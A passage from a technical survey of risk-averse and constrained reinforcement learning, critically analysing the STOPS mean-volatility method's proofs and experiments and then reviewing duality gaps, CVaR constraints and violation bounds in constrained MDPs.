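where a′ is an action the policy would take in the next state. The estimate for the next state stands in for the rest of the run. (Xu and colleagues multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that Q is on the same scale as a single reward.)

Suppose the delivery robot chooses each route half the time, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. A batch of 160 transitions that matches the occupancy measure exactly contains 80 departures, 20 slow deliveries, 16 quick ones, 3 locked gates, 1 fall and 40 steps in the final state. The average reward is (200 + 320 − 40)/160, so y = 3. The changed reward is 6 for a slow delivery, −8 for a quick one, 0 for a locked gate and −224 for the fall. With these rewards, Q at the depot is −4.4 for the alley and 1.5 for the road.

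The PPO variant that Xu and colleagues use subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving far from the old policy. Its exact solution multiplies each action's old probability by exp(Q/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 5, the odds of taking the road increase by a factor of exp(5.9/5), or about 3.25, so its probability rises from 50% to 76%. The agent then collects a new batch, in which y would be about 2.7, and repeats the update. With exact values, the natural policy gradient makes the same kind of change.

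The February 2022 text has an extra factor of 1 − γ in the formula for y, which at γ = 0.99 would make y a hundred times too small. Its pseudo-code uses the plain average, and the published version corrects the formula.

Xu and colleagues describe MVPI as repeating steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops improving, and only then updating y. They credit the faster training of STOPS to its single update. But Zhang, Liu and Whiteson's practical version of MVPI also takes one gradient step at a time, so the two methods differ less than this description suggests, and STOPS mainly adds the analysis.

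### Networks that barely move

The policy and the critic are both two-layer networks of the form

f(s, a) = (1/√m) Σ b_v × max(0, θ_v · (s, a)),

where the sum runs over m hidden units and (s, a) is a list of numbers that describes the state and action. Each b_v is randomly +1 or −1 and never changes. Training adjusts only the weights θ, and keeps them within a distance Υ of their random starting values. The policy is the softmax of f times a number τ that grows during training.

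If the movement is spread evenly over the m units, each unit's weights move by at most Υ/√m. With Υ = 1 and m = 10,000, this bound is 0.01. Few units then switch between active and inactive, so the network stays nearly linear in its weights, as in the risk-neutral proofs of Liu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues.

### The theorem and a term that does not shrink

For the natural policy gradient, Xu and colleagues state that, with probability 1 − δ, the best of K policies falls short of the optimal mean-volatility score by at most

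(log|A| + 9Υ² + M² + 4c₃M(1 − γ)²λ) / ((1 − γ)√K) + the average of ε_k over the K iterations.

Here |A| is the number of actions, M bounds the network's initial output and c₃ comes from an assumption discussed below. The PPO version has a different constant but the same form. The part before the average shrinks like 1/√K, the rate Xu and colleagues give in their introduction and conclusion. A remark after the theorems gives 1/K instead, which the formulas do not support. With ten actions, Υ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this part takes about 128 million iterations to fall to 0.1, even with M and c₃ set to zero. As with the risk-neutral bounds, real runs may need far fewer.

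The error ε_k collects what goes wrong in a single iteration. For the whole bound to shrink like 1/√K, each part of ε_k has to shrink at least that fast, which takes the following resources, leaving out constants:

| Part of ε_k | Shrinks with | Amount needed | For K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise, T^(−1/4) | Batch size T | K² | 10,000 transitions |
| Curvature of the network, k × m^(−1/4) | Width m | K⁶ | 10¹² units |
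| Critic's unfinished training, K_TD^(−1/2) | Critic updates K_TD | K | 100 updates |
| Υ | Nothing | – | – |

The last row is a problem because the critic's error contains a term of order Υ that doesn't shrink as the width or the number of updates grows. Averaging over K iterations leaves this constant unchanged, so the printed bound never falls below a multiple of Υ. With PPO, the term likewise leaves a remainder of order Υ/(1 − γ) times a mismatch coefficient.

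One can't remove the remainder term by choosing a tiny Υ, because the proof assumes that the network can represent the Q function of every policy. With a tiny Υ, it can represent only functions close to its random starting point. With Υ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the remainder could be as large as the rewards.

The term appears in the critic lemma, the PPO update error and both theorems in both versions of the paper, so it doesn't look like an isolated misprint. It may still be an artefact of the proof, since Liu and colleagues obtained a risk-neutral bound that does go to zero. But taken literally, the theorem guarantees only that the best policy is within a fixed distance of the optimum, which is weaker than the claim that STOPS finds a globally optimal policy.

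### What the guarantee covers

The five questions from the discussion of risk-neutral guarantees have these answers for STOPS:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Objective | Mean minus λ times reward volatility |
| Policies | Softmax policies from wide two-layer networks |
| Gradients | Estimated from samples of the current policy |
| Main assumptions | Bounded mismatch, an expressive network, spread-out data, convergence of the average reward |
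| Which policy | The best of K |

Bisi and colleagues' inequality relates the objective to the variance of the return. Xu and colleagues use it to show that a multiple of the mean-volatility score is a lower bound on the mean-variance score, provided that the weight on volatility is 1/(1 − γ) times the weight on the variance of the return. At γ = 0.99, a volatility weight of 1 therefore corresponds to a variance weight of only 0.01. Xu and colleagues maximise this lower bound, which is a reasonable heuristic but may not give the best mean-variance score.

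The pseudo-code returns the last policy, but the theorem covers only the best of the K policies. The training batches already provide rough estimates of each policy's mean and volatility, so finding the best one is a minor difficulty.

The theorem assumes spread-out data, meaning that under every policy, the probability that a state-action pair lies within distance u of any given plane through the origin is at most proportional to u. Most finite problems violate this assumption because a plane can pass exactly through a pair that has positive probability. The theorem also requires finitely many actions, because log|A| appears in the bound. It therefore suits problems with continuous states and few actions.

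### Assuming that the average reward converges

The theorems themselves cite only the assumptions about the network and the spread of the data. Their proofs also rely on bounded concentrability and, for the natural policy gradient, on a limit to the sampling noise. A further assumption, in the appendix, is that the policies' expected returns J(π_k) approach that of the best risk-averse policy π*:

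J(π*) − J(π_k) ≤ c₃/√k.

The proof also deals with errors in y, the estimate of the average reward. Let y* be the mean per-step reward of π*. Evaluating π* with the current estimate y_k instead of y* lowers its score by exactly λ(y* − y_k)², the same parabola that Xia and Ma used for their search. If y_k converges to y*, this loss disappears, leaving an ordinary problem with fixed rewards.

Xu and colleagues justify the assumption by citing Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who proved convergence at this rate with similar networks. But those results concern an agent that maximises the average reward. STOPS maximises a modified reward that depends on y, and π* is usually not the policy with the highest average reward. The risk-neutral theorems therefore don't imply the assumption. The assumption presupposes that the search over y succeeds, but mean-variance methods get stuck in that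 search.

The inequality also limits the difference between the two expected returns in only one direction. A policy with a higher expected return than π* satisfies it automatically, although its y may be far from y*. In the earlier choice between a sure 0 and a coin toss for −1 or 3, with λ = 0.3, the sure 0 is optimal, so y* = 0. An agent that always picks the toss has y = 1, so it satisfies the assumption, but its loss stays at 0.3. (STOPS assumes that the state and action determine the reward, but moving the result of the toss into the next state gives a similar example.) The proof needs the absolute difference between the two returns to shrink, which is a stronger assumption than the printed one.

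### The sign error in VARAC

The background to this assumption is a 2020 paper in which Zhong and colleagues published VARAC, the variance-constrained actor-critic, with a proof that it reaches a global optimum at the same 1/√K rate. According to Xu and colleagues, the proof mistakenly flips the sign of the difference between y* and the current y from one line to the next. This error invalidates a later inequality that the rest of the proof needs.

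In Xu and colleagues' own version of this step, the term is λ(y* − y_k)², which is never negative, so one can't simply drop it from an upper bound, as one could if its sign were flipped. One has to show that it becomes small, which Xu and colleagues don't do either. They write that they deal with the problem by introducing the assumption about average rewards.

The February text calls the VARAC analysis after the error "questionable", and the published version states only that its validity is unclear. Neither version settles whether the VARAC proof can be repaired. Because of the error, the February text claims the first proof of global convergence for this kind of alternating policy search. A fairer description is that the new proof is conditional and states a condition the VARAC proof missed.

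They also distinguish the two algorithms by the data each learns from, saying that VARAC has to learn from consecutive runs because it penalises the variance of cumulative rewards. This seems to conflict with their pseudo-code for VARAC, which samples a batch of transitions and sets y to the average per-step reward, exactly as STOPS does. The clear difference in the pseudo-code is that VARAC trains two critics, one for the reward and one for its square, while STOPS needs only one.

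### Ten actions again

The proofs also require bounded concentrability, although the theorem statements omit this condition. For each policy π_k, Xu and colleagues take the ratio of π*'s occupancy measure to π_k's, square it, average it over the experience of π_k and take the square root. The result must stay below a fixed constant c₀ throughout training, and so must similar quantities for states alone and for stationary distributions.

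This condition can fail in the earlier example with ten actions, where nine give a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 2. If the agent picks the good action with probability p, the coefficient is 1/√p, or about 3.2 for a uniform policy. Starting from that policy, STOPS stops choosing the good action, as MVPI does, but more gradually because it updates the policy once per iteration. The coefficient reaches 100 when p falls to 1 in 10,000 and keeps growing, so no constant can bound it for all K. The mean reward also approaches 0 instead of 2, which violates the assumption about average rewards.

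The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this problem, so the example doesn't refute it. Having a single state also violates the condition on spread-out data, but adding irrelevant random numbers to the state would fix that without removing the local optimum. The example does show that the assumptions exclude the kind of local optimum that a global guarantee is supposed to deal with. A user can't check these assumptions in advance, because they concern the policies that training will produce.

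Bounded concentrability is not enough by itself. Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.25. Then y = 0.5 and every action has a changed reward of 0, so exact updates never change the policy. The concentrability coefficient stays at 2, but the score stays at −0.25, while the best possible score is 2. Sampling noise would eventually move a real agent away from this point, in one direction or the other.

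### Do short pieces make training safer?

Xu and colleagues argue that an agent is much less likely to enter hazardous states if it doesn't learn from whole long runs. It can instead learn from segments of long runs, short runs or a mixture of both.

If the danger per step is constant, short runs are as dangerous as long ones for the same amount of experience. For example, if every step has a 0.1% chance of an accident, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one, and a run of ten steps has only a 1% chance. But a hundred runs of ten steps, which provide as much experience as the long run, also have a 63% chance. Short runs help when the danger per step grows with the distance from the start, for example because a robot drifts off course or its battery runs down. In that case, bringing the robot back before it gets into trouble protects it, and one could do this with any learning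 algorithm.

Cutting long runs into segments offers no such protection, because the robot has already been through the whole run before anyone divides the record. An archive of safe experience would help, but STOPS needs new data from the current policy at every iteration. Xu and colleagues note that one can adapt the mean-volatility approach to reuse old data, and that they chose the form that needs new data because it is easier to analyse.

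Runs that start from the usual point and stop after a few steps are safer when danger lies far away, but they may not contain what the agent needs to learn. With γ = 0.99, the first ten steps carry only 9.6% of the discounted weight in the occupancy measure. Suppose corridor A gives a reward of 1 per step, except at step 50, where the floor gives way and the reward is −1,000. Corridor B always gives 0.9. The discounted returns are about −506 for A and 90 for B, but in ten-step runs A looks better and neither corridor shows any volatility. Temporal-difference learning doesn't help, because the value estimate at the end of each run covers states the agent has never visited.

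The agent can sample properly from the occupancy measure by restarting with probability 1 − γ at every step. At γ = 0.99, runs then last 100 steps on average, and about 5% last more than 300. Around 60% of the runs through corridor A would reach the weak floor. The agent can instead start short runs in the middle of the corridor, which is easy in a simulator but requires someone to place a real robot there.

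More favourably, bounded concentrability concerns only the places that the best risk-averse policy visits. If that policy avoids the stairs, the learner doesn't have to cover them to meet the condition. But the learner still has to discover that the alley is dangerous, and STOPS provides no warning before the first fall.

### Risks that volatility cannot see

The price of learning from separate transitions is that volatility ignores whether bad steps come together. Compare a stream of rewards that alternates between +1 and −1 with a coin toss that fixes every reward at +1 or at −1 for ever. At γ = 0.99:

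| | Alternating rewards | One coin toss for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-step reward | 0.005 | 0 |
| Reward volatility | 1.00 | 1 |
| Return | 0.50 | 100 or −100 |
| Variance of the return | 0 | 10,000 |
| CVaR of the return, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | −100 |

The coin toss reaches the upper limit in Bisi and colleagues' inequality, and the alternating stream is as far below it as possible. Yet with λ = 1, the coin toss scores −1 and the alternating stream −0.995, so STOPS would barely distinguish them. If the coin fixed the rewards at 1.01 or −0.99 instead, the coin toss would score −0.990 and STOPS would choose it, although half of all runs would lose 99.

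This matters for the safety argument because Xu and colleagues use "hazardous state" to mean one from which the future is bad, which is closer to the coin toss than to the alternating stream. Volatility penalises a chance of falling into such a state, but no more than harmless swings of the same size. An agent that is certain to fall into one may escape the penalty. For example, a constant reward of −1 has no volatility, so at λ = 1.1 it scores −1, which is better than the alternating stream's −1.09.

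Ranking by volatility can still be better for a trading desk with daily loss limits. A position that swings by a million every day may force the desk to sell before the gains arrive, yet the variance of its return would be zero if the swings were predictable. The case for volatility is therefore strongest where each step's loss is harmful in itself, and weaker for a robot that must avoid states it cannot leave.

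### The robot experiments

Xu and colleagues tested STOPS on six simulated robot tasks in Mujoco: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer, Walker2d and two pendulum-balancing tasks. They compared it with MVP, MVPI and VARAC, using λ = 1 throughout. Every method except MVP had one version with the natural policy gradient and one with PPO. They trained each algorithm for a million steps in each of ten independent runs and tested it for 20 episodes after every 10,000 steps. They chose the learning rates by grid search.

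STOPS learned faster and reached a higher average return than the other methods on most tasks, with the largest margins on Walker2d, Hopper and the single pendulum. VARAC usually came next, followed by MVPI. These results are evidence that STOPS can learn, and also a first test of VARAC, which Zhong and colleagues published without experiments.

MVP did badly on every task and stayed at zero on Walker2d and Hopper. Xu and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, meaning rewards that are zero in most states. This explanation is strange, because in the standard versions of both tasks the robot earns a reward at every step while it stays upright. The result may be due more to how this baseline was set up than to MVP itself.

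The experiments give much less information about risk. The curves plot average returns, and the shaded bands are standard errors over the ten training runs, so a narrow band means that training gives similar results each time. The final policy could still have high volatility, or returns that vary a lot from one episode to the next. Xu and colleagues report neither the volatility nor the mean-volatility score that the theorem is about. They also include no risk-neutral PPO or natural policy gradient for comparison, so the experiments don't show whether the penalty made the robots more cautious or how much it lowered their average return.

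The experimental settings also differ from the theorem's assumptions. These robots choose from a continuous range of motor forces rather than a finite list of actions. The appendix gives the learning rates but not the width of the networks.

Xu and colleagues did not vary the length of the pieces of experience in any comparison or count visits to hazardous states, though both would have been simple to do. On Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls, so counting falls during training with short and with long runs would have tested the safety claim directly.

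## Constraints on what accumulates over a long run

STOPS penalizes volatility in its objective, so a large enough gain in average reward can offset any amount of volatility. A constraint instead sets a limit that applies however high the reward is. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to every step and a limit for each cost. Higher costs are worse, so the CVaR of a cost is its average over the highest fraction α of outcomes.

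### Four kinds of constraint

- A constraint on the **expected total** limits the average cost of a whole run.
- A constraint on the **risk of the total** limits a risk measure, such as CVaR, of the cost of a whole run.
- A constraint on **per-step risk** applies the risk measure to the cost of a single step, drawn from the occupancy measure.
- A constraint **at every moment** sets a budget that the running total may never exceed, at any point in any run that can occur.

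In a made-up example, a delivery robot makes runs of 100 steps, and each step above the speed limit adds a penalty of 1. Policy A speeds exactly once in every run, at a random step. Policy B never speeds in 99% of runs and speeds at every step in the other 1%.

| Quantity that the constraint limits | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR of the total, α = 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
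| CVaR of a single step's cost, α = 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest running total in any run | 1 | 100 |

At every step, the probability of speeding is 1% under both policies, so any measure of single steps is the same for both, whatever its level α, and so is reward volatility. This is appropriate if every violation does the same harm. But if the motor burns out after 20 steps of speeding in a row, policy A never destroys it and policy B destroys it in one run out of 100. Only the CVaR of the total and the highest running total reflect this difference. Even they don't depend on the order of violations, so in a longer run 20 violations in a row would count the same as 20 scattered ones. Limiting streaks themselves would require a cost that depends on the length of the current streak.

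### Putting a price on the constraint

The usual way to limit an expected total cost is to have the agent maximise its expected reward minus λ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier λ, which is never negative, rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In this method, called primal-dual learning, the policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. When λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost.

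For any λ, the highest penalized score is at least as high as the true constrained optimum, because the best policy that satisfies the constraint keeps its reward and may earn a bonus for staying below the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds is the dual value, and the duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the true optimum.

Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami (2020), in *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, give an example with one state and two actions. One action earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 1, while the other earns −1 and stays 1 below the limit. If an agent picks the first action with probability p, its expected reward and its expected excess over the limit are both 2p − 1. The best permitted policy picks each action with probability 1/2 and earns 0, whereas the best permitted deterministic policy earns −1. Subtracting λ times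 the expected excess from the expected reward gives (1 − λ)(2p − 1), whose maximum over p is |1 − λ|. The minimum of this over λ is 0, at λ = 1, which equals the best permitted reward, so there is no duality gap.

Even the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, doesn't identify the optimal policy, because every policy has the same Lagrangian value there. The agent always takes the first action when λ is just below 1 and always takes the other when λ is just above it. A simple primal-dual learner can alternate between these two policies, so that its average behaviour is optimal even though none of its individual policies is.

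Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for every problem of this kind, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets all the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition). They showed that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits, which rules out a gap by a standard theorem. To prove concavity, they mixed the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different sets of limits. Expected rewards and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so the policy with the mixed measure earns the average of the two rewards and meets the average of the two sets of limits. The best policy for those average limits must earn at least as much.

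They also proved that if a neural network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the extra gap from using the network is of order ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

A zero duality gap does not by itself provide a way to find the optimum. The search over Lagrange multipliers is convex and has only one variable per constraint, but evaluating each choice of multipliers requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Paternain and colleagues say in some places that their primal-dual algorithm reaches the optimum and in others that it reaches a local optimum. The result depends on whether the learner can solve these reinforcement learning problems globally.

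Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address the swings by subtracting (ω/2)λ² from the objective that is maximised over the multiplier λ. In the one-state example, the learner then has a single resting point at p = (1 + ω)/2. With ω = 0.1, it takes the first action 55% of the time and exceeds the limit by 0.1. A smaller ω reduces the excess. Their theorem covers the last policy and allows continuous states and actions, but it assumes gradient domination for every λ. It also assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, where neither the policy nor λ can do better by changing alone, and this already implies a zero duality gap. They extend the algorithm to limits on CVaR and on mean-variance scores, where that assumption is much harder to justify.

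### Why risk constraints can have a gap

The proof by mixing fails for most risk measures because they are not linear in the distribution. In the earlier choice between arm A, which always pays 1, and arm B, which usually pays 3 but sometimes nothing, some mixtures of the two arms have a lower CVaR at α = 0.5 than either arm alone. Suppose the agent maximises its mean payment but must keep this CVaR at 0.95 or higher. It may pick B with a probability of at most 0.25 or at least 0.574. An agent that starts near A and respects the limit throughout training stops at 0.25, with a mean of 1.43, even though always picking B is also permitted and has a mean of 2.7.

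A split set of permitted policies doesn't always produce a duality gap. In this case there is none, because the policy with the highest mean meets the limit anyway. A gap appears when reward and safety pull in opposite directions. Take a made-up machine with a fast setting, which earns 1 and has a safety score of 0, and a slow setting, which earns nothing and has a safety score of 1. The CVaR of the safety score at α = 0.5 must be at least 0.5. (Since a higher score is better, this is the average of the lower half.)

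If the agent picks the slow setting with probability q, the CVaR is 0 up to q = 0.5 and 2q − 1 above it. To meet the limit, the agent needs q = 0.75, which earns 0.25. With multiplier λ, always choosing fast scores 1 − 0.5λ and always choosing slow scores 0.5λ. No mixture scores higher than the better of the two, because CVaR is convex under mixing. The upper bound is lowest at λ = 1, where both settings score 0.5. This dual value is twice the true optimum, even though always choosing slow meets the limit by a wide margin.

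With this multiplier, a primal-dual learner always picks either the always-fast or the always-slow policy, never the best one. Averaging its policies solved the problem in the one-state example with expected costs, but here it gives a worse result, since an equal mixture has a CVaR of 0.

Robust constraints, which must hold under the least favourable model, have the same problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns 1 per step in its home state but must spend some of its time in another state. One action leaves home with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the reward is leaving too often, while the worst case for the constraint is leaving too rarely. The two worst cases therefore come from different models, and neither worst-case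 value is linear in a single occupancy measure.

The paper's numerical illustration sets the threshold at 1, which no policy can meet because the constraint's value is at most 2/9 under the other settings. At a threshold of 1/9, the paper's formulas give a true optimum of 1.700 and a dual value of 1.727, so there is a small duality gap.

Their algorithm, RRPO, avoids multipliers. It keeps a target for the reward and checks the current policy at each iteration:

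1. If the policy breaks a limit by more than a tolerance, improve the value of that constraint.
2. If it meets the limits but its reward is well below the target, improve the reward.
3. If it passes both checks, store it and set the target to its reward.

After T iterations, both the shortfall in reward and the excess over the limits are of order 1/√T plus a term that more training doesn't remove. That term is proportional to c, the largest distance between any two models in the uncertainty set. An earlier version of the paper left it out, an error found during public review. The proof also requires every policy to visit every state with some minimum probability, even under its worst-case model. In a 4 × 6 grid with a short path that becomes dangerous when the floor is slippery, RRPO learned the longer, safe path, while the non-robust method it builds on learned the short one.

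### Choosing the threshold before the price

For CVaR, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula makes it possible to avoid the gap. Once the threshold η is fixed, the risk constraint is an ordinary limit on an expected value, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies. With η = 1 in the machine example, the limit becomes 1 − 2(1 − q) ≥ 0.5, so q must be at least 0.75, and the dual gives the correct value of 0.25. In the example with two arms, η = 1 permits probabilities up to 0.25, and η = 3 permits probabilities of 0.574 or higher. Each threshold covers one piece of the split set, so a search over thresholds covers both.

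The gap arises when the threshold can still change after the Lagrange multiplier is set, because "always fast" and "always slow" can then each use their own best threshold.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* builds its method, SRCPO, on this two-level structure. The method covers spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all quantiles with more weight on the worse ones. CVaR is the special case with equal weight on the worst fraction α and none on the rest. For the other measures, a function replaces the threshold. SRCPO approximates this function with a limited number of pieces, and the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of pieces.

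The inner level learns a policy for fixed thresholds, with the accumulated cost as part of the state. To find the best thresholds, the outer level of SRCPO keeps a probability distribution over candidates and shifts it towards those whose current policies get the most reward after a penalty for violating the constraints. It uses a distribution because trying all the thresholds takes time exponential in the number of constraints, and following a gradient could end at a local optimum. Both levels run at the same time.

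The paper proves that this method converges to the optimum, and states that earlier methods for risk constraints guaranteed only local convergence. The proof assumes that the enlarged state, which includes the accumulated cost, can take only finitely many values, that the set of candidate thresholds is finite, and that some policy meets the limits strictly. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound how long the search takes.

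In the experiments, simulated robots walked, drove to targets and pressed buttons. SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limits. The paper suggests that SRCPO's optimality guarantee is the likely reason. That is doubtful, because the guarantee does not cover continuous tasks like these. It also does not cover networks that are not given the accumulated cost, which the experiments withheld to keep the comparison fair.

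Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to per-step risk. Their method is exact if Slater's condition holds throughout some region containing the best thresholds. Nobody knows this region in advance, so in practice the algorithm searches all thresholds and relies on a good starting guess.

They leave open whether full strong duality holds without such a condition. If full strong duality allows the threshold to be chosen after the Lagrange multiplier, the machine example shows that it can fail. With a plain expected reward and a CVaR constraint, an agent that chooses a setting at every step has a duality gap of 0.25. The constraint qualification does hold in this example, for instance for thresholds from 0.8 to 1, so their own formulation gives the right answer.

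The algorithm has a weaker guarantee than the formulation. It takes gradient steps on the thresholds and Lagrange multipliers, and updates the policy each time with a standard learner such as PPO. The theorem guarantees a nearly stationary point after on the order of 1/ε⁸ rounds, which is 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Every round requires an approximately optimal policy for the current thresholds and multipliers.

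Lee and colleagues tested the method with a simple simulated robot that has to avoid obstacles, and compared it with PPO without any constraint:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained robot had no violations in its last ten test episodes on any task. But on Button it lost 89% of the reward, which suggests that it mostly stayed away from the buttons. On Push it earned more than unconstrained PPO. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so PPO had probably settled on a poor policy there.

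### Remembering the cost so far

The best policy under a limit on the CVaR of the total depends on the cost so far, just as the best policy for static CVaR depends on past rewards. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, measured how much this matters in a small problem with ten steps. Going for the maximum earns 25 and costs 25, but the limit is 15. They searched for the best policy of each type:

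| Limit of 15 applies to | Policy sees only the state | Policy also sees the cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| CVaR of the cost, α = 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| CVaR of the cost, α = 0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

When the constraint limits the mean total, memory makes no difference. At α = 0.1, memory raises the reward by almost half, because the agent can take risks when the total is low early in the run and act cautiously when it is high.

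Yang and colleagues' algorithm, RAC, gives the policy the accumulated cost's rank among all the costs the agent might have accumulated on reaching the current state, rather than the cost itself. RAC also splits the limit on the whole run into a limit at each state by adding a quantile of past costs to a quantile of future costs. This sum is an upper bound on the true quantile, so the split can be too strict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be suboptimal.

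### Constraints that stop exploration

An agent can also fail under a risk constraint because it never discovers the good policies that the constraint permits. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a version of the Guarded Maze with costs. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there, and the long path always costs 4. The CVaR of the cost at α = 0.05 must stay below 5. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average but has a CVaR of 20, so only the long path satisfies the constraint. An existing risk-averse method, WCSAC, often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the long path's cost and therefore didn't explore it.

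The ORAC method explores with a separate policy. It trains several networks to predict rewards and costs and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. While exploring, the agent shifts its actions towards those with a high optimistic estimate of the reward and a low optimistic estimate of the CVaR of the cost. If this CVaR estimate is below the limit, ORAC lowers the weight on the cost for that step, and if it is above, ORAC raises the weight. The shift shrinks to zero over training.

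| Chance of a guard | Method | Runs that found the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 15% | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 10% | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

Each figure comes from ten training runs, and failed runs count as 500,000 steps. The maze also contained a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards the long path, because agents had not explored that path enough in early experiments. McCarthy and colleagues also tried SRCPO's risk calculation in this maze. It failed under all conditions, despite SRCPO's proof of convergence for finite problems, and they attributed the failure to a harder optimisation problem.

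The advantage was smaller in other tasks. In one where a robot presses buttons, the limit was 10, and at α = 0.5 ORAC's CVaR was 9.6 and WCSAC's was 11.9. However, the results varied by about 3 between training runs. At α = 0.25, both methods exceeded the limit. In a simulated building with rare power cuts, both stayed within the limit, and the average reward was −1,299 for ORAC and −1,418 for WCSAC.

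ORAC aims for a policy that is safe once training is over. It does not guarantee safe exploration, and an agent that seeks out uncertain states may well break the limit more often during training.

### Counting violations during learning

If the agent learns in the real world, the violations during training matter too. Theorists measure both regret, which here is the agent's total shortfall from the best permitted policy, and violation, the total amount by which the agent exceeds the limit. If both grow more slowly than the amount of experience T, their averages over T go to zero.

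In 2020, Bai and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for long-term constraints with unknown transition probabilities. Their method has a tuning parameter g between 0 and 1/2. Regret is of order T^(1/2+g) and constraint violation is of order T^(1−g/2), so lowering g reduces the regret bound but raises the violation bound. At g = 1/3, both are of order T^(5/6). Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for a bound of order √T.

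The definition of violation differs between results. Under the weaker definition, a run below the limit cancels a run above it. A learner that alternates between the two actions of the one-state example therefore has a total violation of zero, although it exceeds the limit in every other run. Under the stronger definition, which Bai and colleagues already use for violation, every excess counts in full, so the same learner's total violation is 500,000 after a million runs. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue for the stronger definition with the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few serious breaches can do harm that later caution cannot undo.

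According to their survey, several methods achieve regret and total violation of order √T without cancellation, but their guarantees apply only to an average of the policies. Earlier methods that also guarantee the last policy had rates of T^0.93 and T^(6/7). Their method, FlexDOME, keeps the total violation nearly constant however long training lasts, with regret of order T^(5/6). It adds a safety margin to the limit and shrinks the margin as the agent learns, but never faster than the remaining errors shrink. FlexDOME also adds a bonus for randomness and a penalty on large multipliers, because swings like those in the one-state example could otherwise exceed the margin.

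Even this strict count uses only the expected cost of each run's policy. With a limit of 1, policy B from the speeding example would never add to the count, although one in a hundred of its runs contains 100 violations.

In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study constraints on the long-run average cost of systems that never restart. They note that a constraint on the discounted cost is not a substitute. Suppose a machine incurs no cost for its first 100 steps and a cost of 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its discounted average cost is 0.37, but its long-run average cost is 1.

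One algorithm stores the running violation in the state, whereas earlier efficient methods mostly adjusted a multiplier. Adjusting a multiplier changes the rewards, so the agent has to learn values that keep changing. With the enlarged state, the reward function stays fixed. The penalty for a further violation is zero while the running total is at or below zero, rises steadily until the total reaches a set threshold, and then stays constant. For finite problems, regret and violation are both of order √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. Earlier efficient methods for this setting reached T^(2/3).

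Over T steps, the number of calculations grows like T^(5/2) times the number of actions and the square of the number of states. With 10 states, 4 actions and a million steps, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷. The theorem's measure of violation also lets amounts below the limit cancel amounts above it, so an agent that has stayed below the limit for a long time can then exceed it without this counting as a violation until the surplus is used up.

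| Result | Regret | Violation | Can good runs or steps cancel bad ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, g = 1/3 | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) | Not for violation |
| Zuo and colleagues | T^(5/6) | Nearly constant | No |
| Yu and colleagues | √T | √T | Yes |

The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) plans with a slightly looser limit when the agent may exceed the actual limit slightly (relaxed feasibility), and with a slightly tighter one when it may not (strict feasibility). *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) proves a regret of order K^(3/4) over K runs for an agent that must also learn a compact description of its states.

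### A budget that holds at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a car's fuel as an example. A car cannot run on expected fuel or on fuel it will get later, so its fuel use must stay within the tank's capacity at every point of the journey. Refuelling counts as a negative cost.

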